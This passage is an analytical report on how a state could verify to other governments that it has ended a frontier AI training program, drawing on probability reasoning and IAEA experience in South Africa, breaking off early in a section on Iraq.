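# Proving that a state has abandoned its national frontier AI training program

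## What would a state have to show to prove that it has stopped?

A frontier AI model is one that is at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Building one takes many specialised chips, months of computation and people with rare skills. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap or halt such work, and a joint project could replace national ones. A state that wanted to join such an arrangement might first have to give up its own national effort. It would then have to prove to other governments, some with good reason to doubt it, that the effort was no longer under way.

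The state would have to persuade a group of governments, here called the coalition, that can grant or refuse what it wants. The coalition would need an inspectorate to check the state's claims, starting from a declaration, the state's own written account of its past and present program. States already do this for nuclear material, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the inspectorate.

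No public evidence shows that any state has ever closed a frontier training program. Even a mutual pause exists only as a proposal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035. Practical experience has to come from other fields, such as nuclear disarmament. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) counts three major cases in which international inspectors systematically checked that a state had given up its nuclear weapons effort: South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Kelley took part in all three and warns that none of them is a template for the next.

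### Runs and programs

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that finds them. The weights start as random values. In pre-training, software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far the model's predictions are from the text that comes next, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

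A frontier training run is all the computation that produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time, including large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing, so a rule that counted only pre-training would let a state keep improving a model it already had. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on pre-training but acknowledge that governments may later have to address what comes after it.

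Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. This equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the duration. Ignoring coordination losses, the same run could use 10,000 chips for 100 days or 1,000 chips for 1,000 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might split a large run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that a state evading a ban would have a strong incentive to do so.

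*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets the threshold for large-scale training at thousands of high-end chips working over several months, and estimates that frontier development in early 2025 used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips. Its definition doesn't name a chip model, because today's industrial hardware may later be sold to consumers. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a state that kept training at last year's level would, strictly speaking, have stopped frontier training by falling behind. A coalition that cares about what the models can do would have to specify a fixed amount of computing in the agreement and revise it on a schedule.

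A frontier training program outlasts any single training run. It consists of the chips, sites, staff, data, code, weights and budget that a state directs at frontier runs, and some of these are much easier to hide than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names computing, algorithms and data as the main drivers of progress. According to a count cited in the paper, researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, but adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. To learn which ones still work, a team needs a larger machine, which is more visible to inspectors.

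Scher's working estimate is that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier development. They keep their knowledge when their employer closes, which is one reason an empty data centre is weak evidence that a program has ended.

The declaration would also have to cover private companies, which may hold most of the chips in a country. If it covered only government facilities, private data centers would be an obvious place to hide continued training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the government responsible for proving compliance and for constraining the companies on its territory.

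### Four claims in one sentence

"We have stopped" can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

The least demanding claim is that no training run is under way. It concerns the present and, in practice, sites the inspectorate already knows about. Inspectors could visit the declared data centres and look for a run in progress. Or, as Scher and Thiergart describe, they could add up the chip-hours that verified work accounts for and show that too few remain for a prohibited run. A state can truthfully satisfy this claim by pausing its training until the inspectors leave.

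A state makes a stronger claim when it says it has removed or converted its training capacity. Removal means that the chips have left the country or no longer exist. Conversion means that they remain but are used for something else, such as answering users' queries with existing models. Kelley similarly distinguishes nuclear disarmament, which concerns the weapons themselves, from denuclearization, which takes away the infrastructure and materials for making more. With AI, conversion is harder to check than removal because the same chips can often serve users one month and train a model the next.

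The state would also have to show that it is hiding nothing. Both of the claims above can be true of every declared site while the program continues at an undeclared one. Such a site would invalidate the proof, and much of the difficulty lies in ruling it out.

Finally, the state may mean that the program will not restart. Inspectors cannot establish this from anything they observe today, but they can estimate the reconstitution time, which is how long the state would need to resume frontier training. They can also help the coalition lengthen that time or detect a restart early. Gan's model suggests that such assurances weaken over time. In his worked example, a country six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks out at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it breaks out two years in, because both countries have kept installing chips. These figures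 are illustrations, not estimates, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. Where the stock of computing keeps growing, the coalition relies more each year on the state's promise not to use it for training.

Coalitions have not always insisted on all four. South Africa returned to ordinary nuclear inspections and kept large amounts of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Libya had to give up even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process. Kelley attributes the difference to trust. He says outside governments made the decision, since the IAEA's rules would have let either state keep such material under safeguards.

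### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA assesses a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and completeness, meaning that it left nothing out. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* is a transcript of former IAEA staff recalling the early 1990s for PNNL, a US national laboratory. One of them remembers the expression taking shape in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, where the group decided that correctness did not already imply completeness. Another speaker explains that after Iraq and North Korea, inspectors had concluded that checking what a state chose to show them was no longer good enough.

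Suppose a state declares 40,000 chips at two sites, all of them serving customers. Inspectors test the declaration's correctness by counting the chips at both sites and examining what they are running. This may be technically difficult, but the inspectors have a finite list of items and an address for each. They test its completeness by checking whether the two sites also did work that the logs omit, and whether there is a third site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate tasks, one for undeclared uses of declared machines and one for undeclared machines. If inspectors could complete both, and could also confirm that the declared uses were accurate and permitted, compliance would follow logically.

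Completeness is the hard part to prove, for two reasons. A declaration doesn't tell inspectors where to look for what it omits. And while a single hidden site would disprove the declaration, inspectors could search a thousand buildings, find nothing, and still not know what is in the next one. They therefore have to judge how strongly a series of searches that found nothing supports the claim that the declaration is complete. The usual wording of the nuclear finding reflects this limit. In a March report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) uses the phrase "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", which describes the evidence without claiming that the country has no such material or activities.

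Even this modest finding takes a long time. The agency's fullest verdict on a state, called the broader conclusion, is a formal finding that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the IAEA's figures for 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the latter giving inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 it could confirm only that the declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU again counted 75 states with the conclusion and 63 still waiting for it. Most of the waiting states are under no particular suspicion, but the agency has not yet seen enough to reach a conclusion about what they did not declare.

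It can take decades to discover that a declaration was incomplete. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, which it gained access to in 2019 and 2020. In June 2025, the IAEA (2025) concluded that the locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and reported that Iran had tried to sanitize them. Inspectors could reconstruct this history because uranium leaves particles behind, but a closed computing site offers no obvious equivalent.

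Public information is even more limited for AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification problem into preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to become intractable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Their figures come from Epoch AI, which catalogues AI hardware. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch was looking for large facilities through public sources, and an inspectorate with legal powers, customs records and informants would do better. It would still need to find out where the chips are as well as who bought them.

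### What a clean search is worth

When inspectors find nothing, we can calculate how strongly that supports a state's claim to have stopped. The calculation shows why two honest observers can read the same inspection report and disagree.

Let p be the probability that an observer assigns, before any search, to the state's having a hidden program. Let d be the probability that a search would find the program if there is one. Assume for the moment that there are no false alarms, so a search of an honest state always comes back clean. If the state is cheating, a clean search happens with probability 1 − d. If it is honest, a clean search happens with probability 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes its simplest form when one works with odds. The odds of cheating are p/(1 − p), the probability of cheating divided by the probability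 of honesty, and every clean search multiplies them by 1 − d. After n independent clean searches:

odds of cheating = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)ⁿ

If d = 0.8, each clean search cuts the odds to a fifth. A neutral observer starts at 50%, and a skeptic starts at 90% because of the state's past conduct. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured any of them for AI.

| Clean searches | Neutral observer: odds | Neutral observer: probability of cheating | Skeptic: odds | Skeptic: probability of cheating |
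|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.04 | about 4% | 0.36 | about 26% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 0.072 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.2% | 0.0144 | 1.4% |

After two clean searches, the neutral observer is nearly convinced that the state has stopped, while the skeptic still sees about one chance in four that it is lying. Neither has made a mistake. The skeptic's odds that the state is lying started at nine times the neutral observer's and stay nine times as high in every row, because each clean search reduces both by the same factor. The difference matters less as both odds fall.

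A government that has deceived inspectors once will be believed less when it later tells the truth. One of Kelley's six lessons is that even successful denuclearization may not be universally accepted. Iraq is a severe example. By Kelley's account, the IAEA thoroughly documented in 2003 that no nuclear program of any kind remained there, but the invasion went ahead.

Real searches also produce false alarms. If a search wrongly flags an honest state with probability f, a clean result multiplies the odds of cheating by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which makes it slightly less reassuring than it would be without false alarms. The bigger problem is that an alarm no longer proves cheating. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, one alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by eight and raises the neutral observer's estimate from 50% to 89%, even though one honest state in ten would also trigger an alarm. An inspectorate therefore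 needs a way to follow up an ambiguous finding before anybody acts on it.

### How sure the coalition needs to be

A probability does not by itself tell the coalition what to do. For that it has to weigh two errors. It may wrongly admit a cheat, at a cost L, or wrongly refuse an honest state, at a cost W. If q is the probability of cheating after the searches, admission carries an expected cost of q × L and refusal an expected cost of (1 − q) × W. Admission is the better choice when q × L is less than (1 − q) × W. Dividing both sides by (1 − q) × L gives the rule:

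accept when the odds of cheating, q/(1 − q), are below W/L

Suppose admitting a cheat would be twenty times as bad as turning away an honest state (L = 20W). The threshold is then odds of 0.05, or a little under a 5% probability of cheating. The neutral observer's odds fall below it after two clean searches, to 0.04. The skeptic's odds are still 0.072 after three, so the skeptic needs a fourth.

The rule also reveals assumptions in standards that seem neutral. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions, as an example, that a verifier might consider 90% confidence sufficient. Applied to the state's honesty, that standard is right for a coalition that thinks a wrong admission is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, but too lax for one that thinks it is twenty times as bad.

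Deciding what to count in L and W is a political judgment. L would include whatever a hidden program gained from membership, such as access to shared research, and the advantage of continuing while the others had stopped. Gan's result suggests that L may also rise over time, if members have fewer months to respond to a breakout. W, which is easy to underrate, includes the loss of a useful member and the lesson other governments would draw about whether opening their sites earns them anything. A coalition can also admit a state in stages instead of choosing between full admission and rejection, which reduces the harm from an early mistake.

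On these figures, an observer who begins 99% sure that the state is cheating needs only five clean searches to reach the same threshold. Only an observer who begins completely certain could never be persuaded, because infinite odds stay infinite when divided by five. Five searches is surprisingly few, which is a reason to doubt the arithmetic. Its weak point is the assumption that the searches are independent.

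### When searches do not multiply

Suppose the inspectorate searches by satellite, and one hidden program in ten would be somewhere satellites cannot detect it. If the satellites catch eight in nine of the others, the first search has an overall detection probability of 80%. A clean result cuts the odds to a fifth, as before. A second clean search has much less effect, because half of the programs that escape the first are ones satellites cannot detect. It brings the odds to 0.11 of their starting value, where independent searches would have brought them to 0.04. Further satellite searches can never bring the odds below a tenth of their starting value. The neutral observer's probability therefore stays above about 9% and the skeptic's above about 47%, so neither reaches the threshold of 0.05.

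Searching by a different method can lower the odds further than repeating the same search. If staff interviews had an 80% chance of exposing a program wherever it was located, one round that found nothing after the two satellite searches would lower the neutral observer's odds from 0.11 to 0.022, well under the threshold.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a frontier-scale data centre on the seabed could potentially escape detection completely once it was operating. It also finds that satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would have a much better chance of detecting the facility during construction or maintenance, and it describes the seabed as a much harder route to evasion than the alternatives. A monitoring method that fails against a working site may therefore succeed while the site is being built.

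Small sites are a more ordinary blind spot. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance works reliably for facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that. Small sites also employ fewer people and produce less paperwork, so there are fewer potential informants and fewer documents to find. Methods that seem independent can therefore fail for the same reason. To count them as separate searches, the inspectorate would have to show that what hides a program from one method does not also hide it from the others.

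The problem is worse than the calculation above suggests, because a government that knows where inspectors cannot see will put its program there. The calculation fixed the share of programs in the blind spot at a tenth, as if states chose their sites at random. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat will exploit that part. (This approximation leaves out a cheat who combines small violations in several places.) The d in the formula should therefore be the probability of detecting a program in the best available hiding place, which may be far below the average across sites.

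The value of d is itself a guess. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. That inference is doubtful. The 90% is a planning target rather than a measured rate, and the chance of noticing that declared material is missing is little evidence of the chance of finding an undeclared plant. Hidden AI programs have no comparable target, and nobody has a sample of known hidden programs that could be used to measure how often searches succeed.

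Repeated clean searches are weaker evidence when d is uncertain, even if its average is unchanged. Suppose the inspectorate's methods are equally likely to be very good, with d = 0.95, or mediocre, with d = 0.65, so that d still averages 0.8. Two clean searches would then multiply the odds by about 0.063, the average of 0.05² and 0.35², compared with 0.04 if d were known to be 0.8. The neutral observer, who would have accepted the state after two searches, now needs three, and the skeptic needs five. If the state is cheating, a clean result could be due to poor search methods or bad luck, and repeating the same search helps rule out only bad luck. A coalition could narrow the range for d by testing its inspectors, for instance by having a member hide chips on its own territory for them to find, though a friendly exercise would probably understate what a determined government can do.

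## How did South Africa show that it had given up its nuclear weapons?

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then chosen to destroy them. It did both in secret, and the bombs were gone by the time IAEA inspectors came to check its account. The inspectors had to reconstruct the program's history from uranium, paperwork and leftover parts. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) is a first-hand account by the only member of the team with clearance to examine the weapon designs.

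Two state bodies ran the program. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium, and Armscor, the arms manufacturer, built most of the devices at a site near Pretoria called Circle. By November 1989 they had finished six devices and made the highly enriched uranium (HEU) core of a seventh. All were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of HEU into another. The design is simple but needs a lot of uranium, which later helped the inspectors because a hidden bomb would have left a large amount of uranium unaccounted for.

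### Ending the program before announcing it

The IAEA director general's report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the sequence of events. In November 1989 the government decided to stop producing nuclear weapons. The pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium (HEU) for them, closed in February 1990. On 26 February President F. W. de Klerk issued a written order to dismantle the devices, melt down their uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, on 10 July 1991. The last of the HEU was back at the AEC by 6 September. Ten days later a safeguards agreement came into force, which opened all of the country's nuclear material to inspection.

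By then South Africa had melted its weapons down into ingots and put them in storage. It had built the weapons before it joined the treaty, so building them had not violated the treaty. Its safeguards agreement required it to list its nuclear material but not to explain where the material had come from. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the inventory that South Africa submitted in 1991 did not mention weapons, and the IAEA's first verification report, in September 1992, mentioned no sign of them either. For twenty months after it joined the treaty, South Africa could meet its legal duties without disclosing its former weapons program, which was what other governments most wanted to know about.

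De Klerk told parliament about the program on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of its documents, and staff finished the day before his speech. Some documents survived, and the inspectors relied heavily on them. One former inspector in the PNNL transcript was relieved that de Klerk spoke first. He recalls that South Africa had declared more HEU than its research reactor could account for, and that the agency would otherwise have had to say so itself.

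### Following the uranium

Inspectors could test the correctness of the declaration by measuring the uranium in the AEC's stores. To test its completeness, they had to find out whether South Africa had ever made more HEU than it now showed them. In November 1991 the IAEA's director general gave this task to a team of senior safeguards staff, who began with the enrichment plants.

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238. An enrichment plant divides the uranium fed into it into a product with more uranium-235 and a remainder with less, known as tails or depleted uranium. It cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so over the plant's lifetime:

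uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

If the declared amounts on the right add up to less than the feed, some uranium-235 is missing, and a concealed stock of HEU is one possible reason. The test suited South Africa well because all of its homemade HEU came from one plant, the pilot plant.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, but it found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both the pilot plant and a larger, semi-commercial plant. It did not publish their size. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, tried to estimate it from public statements by South African officials and an unpublished figure for the tails. His calculation shows why such a balance can be so uncertain even though the principle behind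 it is simple.

The AEC had measured its enriched products precisely but had paid little attention to the tails, which it regarded as waste. They sat in some 600 cylinders, filled in layers, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. The AEC estimated the average at 0.456%, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Put in grams, a kilogram of natural uranium contains 7.11 g of uranium-235 and a kilogram of these tails contained about 4.56 g. For every kilogram of tails, therefore, roughly 2.55 g had gone into enriched products. Cochran put the total weight of the tails at 370,643 kg, which gives:

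2.55 g × 370,643 ≈ 945 kg of uranium-235 in all products

Multiplying the standard error of 0.71 g per kilogram by the same weight gives 263 kg. Doubling that to cover about 95% of the likely range gives 526 kg, which matches the uncertainty the AEC had announced. The error is large because the calculation depends on a small difference between two numbers, so an uncertainty of about 16% in the tails becomes 28% in the result. A balance of past AI computing would have the same weakness if its largest term were also the least accurately measured.

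Cochran then set aside the tails left over from starting up the plant and from making reactor fuel. That left an estimated 758 kg of uranium-235 in HEU for weapons, still with an uncertainty of 526 kg. Officials had said that this uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred that the discrepancy was below 105 kg, and probably above 88 kg because officials would otherwise have claimed a factor of six. He calculated that this was enough for two more bombs, though it was far smaller than the measurement error. On his figures, the discrepancy would disappear if the tails held about a quarter of a gram more uranium-235 per kilogram than the AEC had estimated, and would double if they held a quarter of a gram less.

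The South African government maintained that the missing uranium was in the tails. Cochran replied that, statistically, a better measurement was as likely to widen the gap as to close it, and he recommended making one.

Unlike Cochran, the IAEA team had the plant's operating records. After the 1992 report, the team returned to South Africa four times. It examined particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, and questioned AEC officials about what it found. The AEC also provided technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. The IAEA reported that, by September 1993, these clarifications had substantially reduced the gap at the pilot plant. It considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium that came out was consistent with the uranium that went in.

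South Africa mined its own uranium, so the plant could have secretly enriched extra feed into extra HEU, and the declared feed would still have matched the declared output. The team therefore also calculated how much HEU the plant could have made in the time it had run, since secret production would have used some of that time. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the plant had logged about 3,000 cascade-days when it closed (a cascade is the chain of linked stages that enriches the uranium). Based on many thousands of records, the team judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared HEU.

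All this depended on the records being genuine. The former inspectors in the PNNL transcript say they had 15 years of them only because staff had ignored a rule to get rid of them. One inspector used the records to reconstruct the plant's operations with a hand calculator. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. The FBI and agencies from several other countries dated the paper and ink, and their results agreed. The inspector had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who had written them. Dating can show when an entry was written but can't show that it was true. To leave false entries of the right age, though, staff would have had to keep misleading logs in the 1970s and 1980s in case a later government joined a treaty and let inspectors in.

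Some uranium remained hard to measure. Filters and other contaminated waste lay in thousands of drums on a hill, where inspectors had trouble drawing a random sample because the drums at the back were hard to reach and there were cobras. Work on some of the HEU waste continued until 2012, although Kelley calls this an accounting problem rather than a worry that the weapons program might return. The IAEA gave the semi-commercial plant a lower priority because it made only low-enriched uranium, and its gap was still unexplained in September 1993.

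By then the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions since November 1991, with more than 150 inspections of individual sites. Kelley estimates that reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds of person-days.

### Checking bombs that no longer existed

Examining the weapons themselves took only about 30 person-days in the field. The IAEA is not supposed to spread knowledge of bomb design, and most of its inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. Its only employee with a suitable clearance was Kelley, who had worked in the US weapons program. He conducted the interviews that touched on design, with some help from a Russian contractor in June 1993. His clearance also prevented him from telling the agency what he had learned, so he gave the director general a statement of his findings that omitted the design details. The IAEA therefore relied largely on Kelley's word about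 whether South Africa's account of its bombs made technical sense.

More of the team could examine other evidence. Armscor had numbered the components, kept a "build-history" logbook for each completed weapon, and saved some of the damaged parts. Inspectors compared the numbers on these parts with the logbooks and with handwritten lists made during dismantling, and found them consistent. In the PNNL transcript, the lead inspector recalls spending about four days on this in a vault full of papers. He could not read Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who could follow it because he had lived in a Dutch-speaking area.

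The inspectors also audited the transfers of HEU between the AEC and Armscor. They concluded that all the HEU the weapons program had received had gone back to the AEC before the safeguards agreement came into force. This was probably the strongest single check on the weapons, because the two organisations had kept separate accounts and a missing core should have shown up as a difference between those accounts.

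South Africa's records were incomplete. The IAEA found no records of how staff had taken apart the experimental models or the first device, which was intended for a demonstration test. Staff had also not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program. Officials said they had treated this uranium as an ordinary metal of little value. Neither kind can fuel a gun-type bomb, and the officials' explanation is plausible, but the inspectors had no way to check it.

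The wording of the agency's conclusions varies with the evidence behind them. The report states that the audit indicated that all the HEU had been returned. Where the team had relied on calculation, as with the plant's output, it called its conclusion "reasonable". For sensitive weapon components, it reported only "no indication" that any remained usable. On undeclared sites, it said only that the agency had no information suggesting that any existed. These statements offer different levels of assurance, and the last depends entirely on how well the agency was able to look for such sites.

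In 1993 inspectors relied mainly on visiting sites and asking questions. They had no commercial satellite images and made almost no use of environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the particles they pick up. Kelley recalls that the team once unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site and traced it to a workshop that had handled both highly enriched and natural uranium.

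The South African government made up for some of this with access. It let inspectors visit every site they asked to see, including places that were not on the government's list. They went to a vault in an ammunition depot, the empty site of a planned reactor and a disused coal mine that had once held the first device. South Africa also gave the IAEA a standing invitation. The lead inspector remembers it as a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone". The IAEA's report describes a narrower offer of full access to locations associated with the former program and case-by-case decisions about anywhere else. An undeclared site would have fallen into the second category. South Africa granted every request, so the difference was never tested.

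### What counted as destroyed

The IAEA team proposed that a weapon component, such as a cut-up bomb casing, should count as destroyed if it met any one of three criteria: its critical dimensions could no longer be measured or reproduced, its function could no longer be recognised, or restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it.

The last condition is the most useful because inspectors only have to make an object's remains worthless to someone starting again, not remove every trace of it. The agency applied the same idea to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert in the 1970s for an underground nuclear test. It agreed with the government that the shafts would be useless once repairing them was harder or more expensive than building new ones. In July 1993, while inspectors watched, workers filled the shafts with sand and cast reinforced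 concrete plugs at several levels.

This test requires that a state gain nothing from what remains of its old program. The state may still be able to start a new one quickly if it has the people, money and materials. South Africa kept all of its HEU, and according to the IAEA, the machine tools that had shaped the bomb parts went to ordinary commercial work after decontamination. Inspectors tracked such equipment until 2004. By then, Kelley says, it had dispersed to other industries and was clearly not serving a weapons program.

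The inspectors needed the remaining design papers as evidence but did not want anyone else to have them, so they asked the government to keep the archive for three months in case questions arose and then destroy it. The former inspectors describe following trucks full of paper into the desert and burning it, but they admit that they could not rule out that copies existed.

### Questions the inspectors agreed not to ask

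The visits were voluntary, and South Africa attached two conditions. Kelley explains that the inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers of equipment, materials, computer codes or expertise, because the country had been under sanctions and the answers might have led to prosecutions of people and companies there. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the bombs, since this could have revealed conventional military secrets soon after a war in Angola. Kelley says that both sides largely kept to these limits, apart from some private conversations, and that the limits did not prevent a successful outcome. Under a separate bilateral arrangement with the United States, American personnel destroyed much of South Africa's capacity to make the missiles.

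The condition on suppliers mattered more than Kelley's judgment suggests. The uranium balance could show only what South Africa had made. If the country had bought HEU abroad, the plant's accounts would still have balanced, and the inspectors had agreed not to investigate foreign supply. There is no evidence of such a purchase, but the agency's case for completeness rested partly on the assumption that none had occurred.

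South Africa reportedly supplied others too. Kelley reports that in 1993 the former weapons workshop at Circle was making magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this may have helped the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to countries including Libya. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione 2004) cites reports that some South African weapons scientists had gone to work in the Middle East and that the AEC had secretly sold equipment to China. These reports are not established findings, but they concern people and skills, while the inspectors had spent most of their effort on uranium.

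Some independent researchers still question whether South Africa ever fully disclosed its production of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and any foreign help, according to South African History Online. The government gave its inventory to the IAEA but would not publish it, saying that it would be unwise to reveal how much material sat in one place, so outsiders could only estimate the amount. Cochran calculated that South Africa had the equivalent of 735 kg of HEU at 90% enrichment, give or take 53 kg. Cirincione gives about 330 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kg at 80%. The second count may be lower partly because it leaves out HEU at lower enrichment levels, and South Africa also used some of its stock as reactor fuel. The public still has no official figure to check either estimate against.

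South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programs, but no international body checked in a comparable way that they had ended. Cirincione reports that the country disbanded both and joined the treaties banning such weapons. It ended the chemical program before ratifying the chemical treaty in 1995. The biological treaty had bound it since 1975, so its biological weapons work in the 1980s was a violation. The nuclear program, which the government invited inspectors to examine, had broken no treaty. South Africa's openness about that program was therefore not evidence about its other weapons programs.

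### Seventeen years to a formal verdict

According to Kelley, the picture of the weapons program was clear within about six months of the announcement. The IAEA officially finished checking the correctness of South Africa's initial report by 1995, but it did not draw the broader conclusion until its statement for 2010.

Doubt about South Africa explains only part of the delay. The IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion without an additional protocol. It had no model for one before 1997, and the Belfer Center dates South Africa's to September 2002. The IAEA then took another eight years to reach the conclusion, even though the government was cooperating and the weapons had been gone since 1991. A coalition that required a finding like this before admitting a member could wait many years.

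By 2010 hardly anyone could have reviewed the original evidence. During the 1993 visits the director general had insisted on keeping all records inside the agency, partly because outsiders had directed so much of the work in Iraq. The team handed in its notes and photographs and shared nothing in detail with member states, so no second set existed. Offices moved and people retired, and when Kelley and others looked for the files in 2004, they found almost none of the detailed material. Some of it turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed it in 2009. The lead inspector says that his notes went into the director general's safe and that he does not know what became of them.

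The IAEA's published conclusions survive, along with the memories of a few retired inspectors. A government that wanted to check the reasoning today could not compare the parts with the logbooks again, because South Africa burned its papers and the agency lost its own. Keeping bomb designs secret was a good reason to restrict the files, but it did not require the agency to store them all in one place.

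### Method and trust

South Africa's success depended on its government's cooperation as well as the inspectors' methods. Most of the inspectors had come from Iraq, where they had spent almost two years using similar techniques on a government that obstructed them. Kelley says they expected more lies and interference in South Africa, but that within a day or two both sides saw that the visits could be cooperative.

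Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos write in the IAEA's own bulletin that inspectors needed extensive cooperation from the South African authorities to gain access to closed plants and operating archives. Without those archives, inspectors could only have placed the uranium gap somewhere within Cochran's margin of 526 kg. The openness was itself evidence that South Africa had disarmed, since a state hiding a few bombs would have taken a serious risk by handing over thousands of detailed records in which any mistake might expose it.

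South Africa's transparency also affected how the inspectors treated gaps in the evidence. One inspector says in the PNNL transcript, "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept certain things". They accepted that no one had recorded the natural uranium, that staff had destroyed most of the secret documents just before the announcement, and that the explanations for the uranium gap came from the organisation under investigation. A hostile observer could have used the same facts to argue that South Africa was hiding something.

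Few observers were that hostile, because political events had made the claim easy to believe. The war in Angola had reached a ceasefire and apartheid was collapsing. Kelley argues that the bombs had never had much military purpose. A government about to hand power to its opponents also has little use for a secret arsenal it will soon lose control of. If these changes led an observer to start with a 10% probability that South Africa was cheating, then under the invented numbers in the earlier calculation, that observer would accept the claim after one clean search, while the skeptic needs four.

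Outside intelligence gave the inspectors only limited help. Soviet and American satellites had spotted the Kalahari test site in 1977, and an American expert briefed the IAEA team before its visits. But documents published by the National Security Archive (2006) show that US intelligence agencies had failed to penetrate the secrecy around the weapons program. The agencies therefore could not independently confirm that South Africa had declared everything.

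The African National Congress (ANC), the main opponent of apartheid, was harder to convince. It welcomed the disclosure but was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement and kept asking questions about the program, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. After winning the 1994 election, the ANC could question the staff and visit the sites itself, and it had no obvious reason to protect its predecessors' secrets. No hidden bomb has come to light since. Inspectors cannot arrange this kind of check by a former opponent, and a state that abandons a program without changing its government cannot offer it.

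The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports that South Africa still holds several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it regards as a strategic national asset. Cochran estimated that its stock in the early 1990s was enough for twelve bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima.

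## Why could Iraq not prove that it had disarmed?

By the end of 1992 Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons program, and it had secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons. For the next ten years it failed to convince the UN Security Council that it had disarmed. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, expecting to find stockpiles that did not exist. South Africa had also disarmed in secret and destroyed many of its papers, so secrecy alone does not explain why governments believed South Africa but not Iraq.

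### A declaration of a few paragraphs

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led force drove it out early in 1991. Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the Security Council kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and the IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear ones. The inspectors could go anywhere, at any time, and question anyone. Kelley thinks no disarmament inspectors had held such wide powers since Germany's defeat in 1945.

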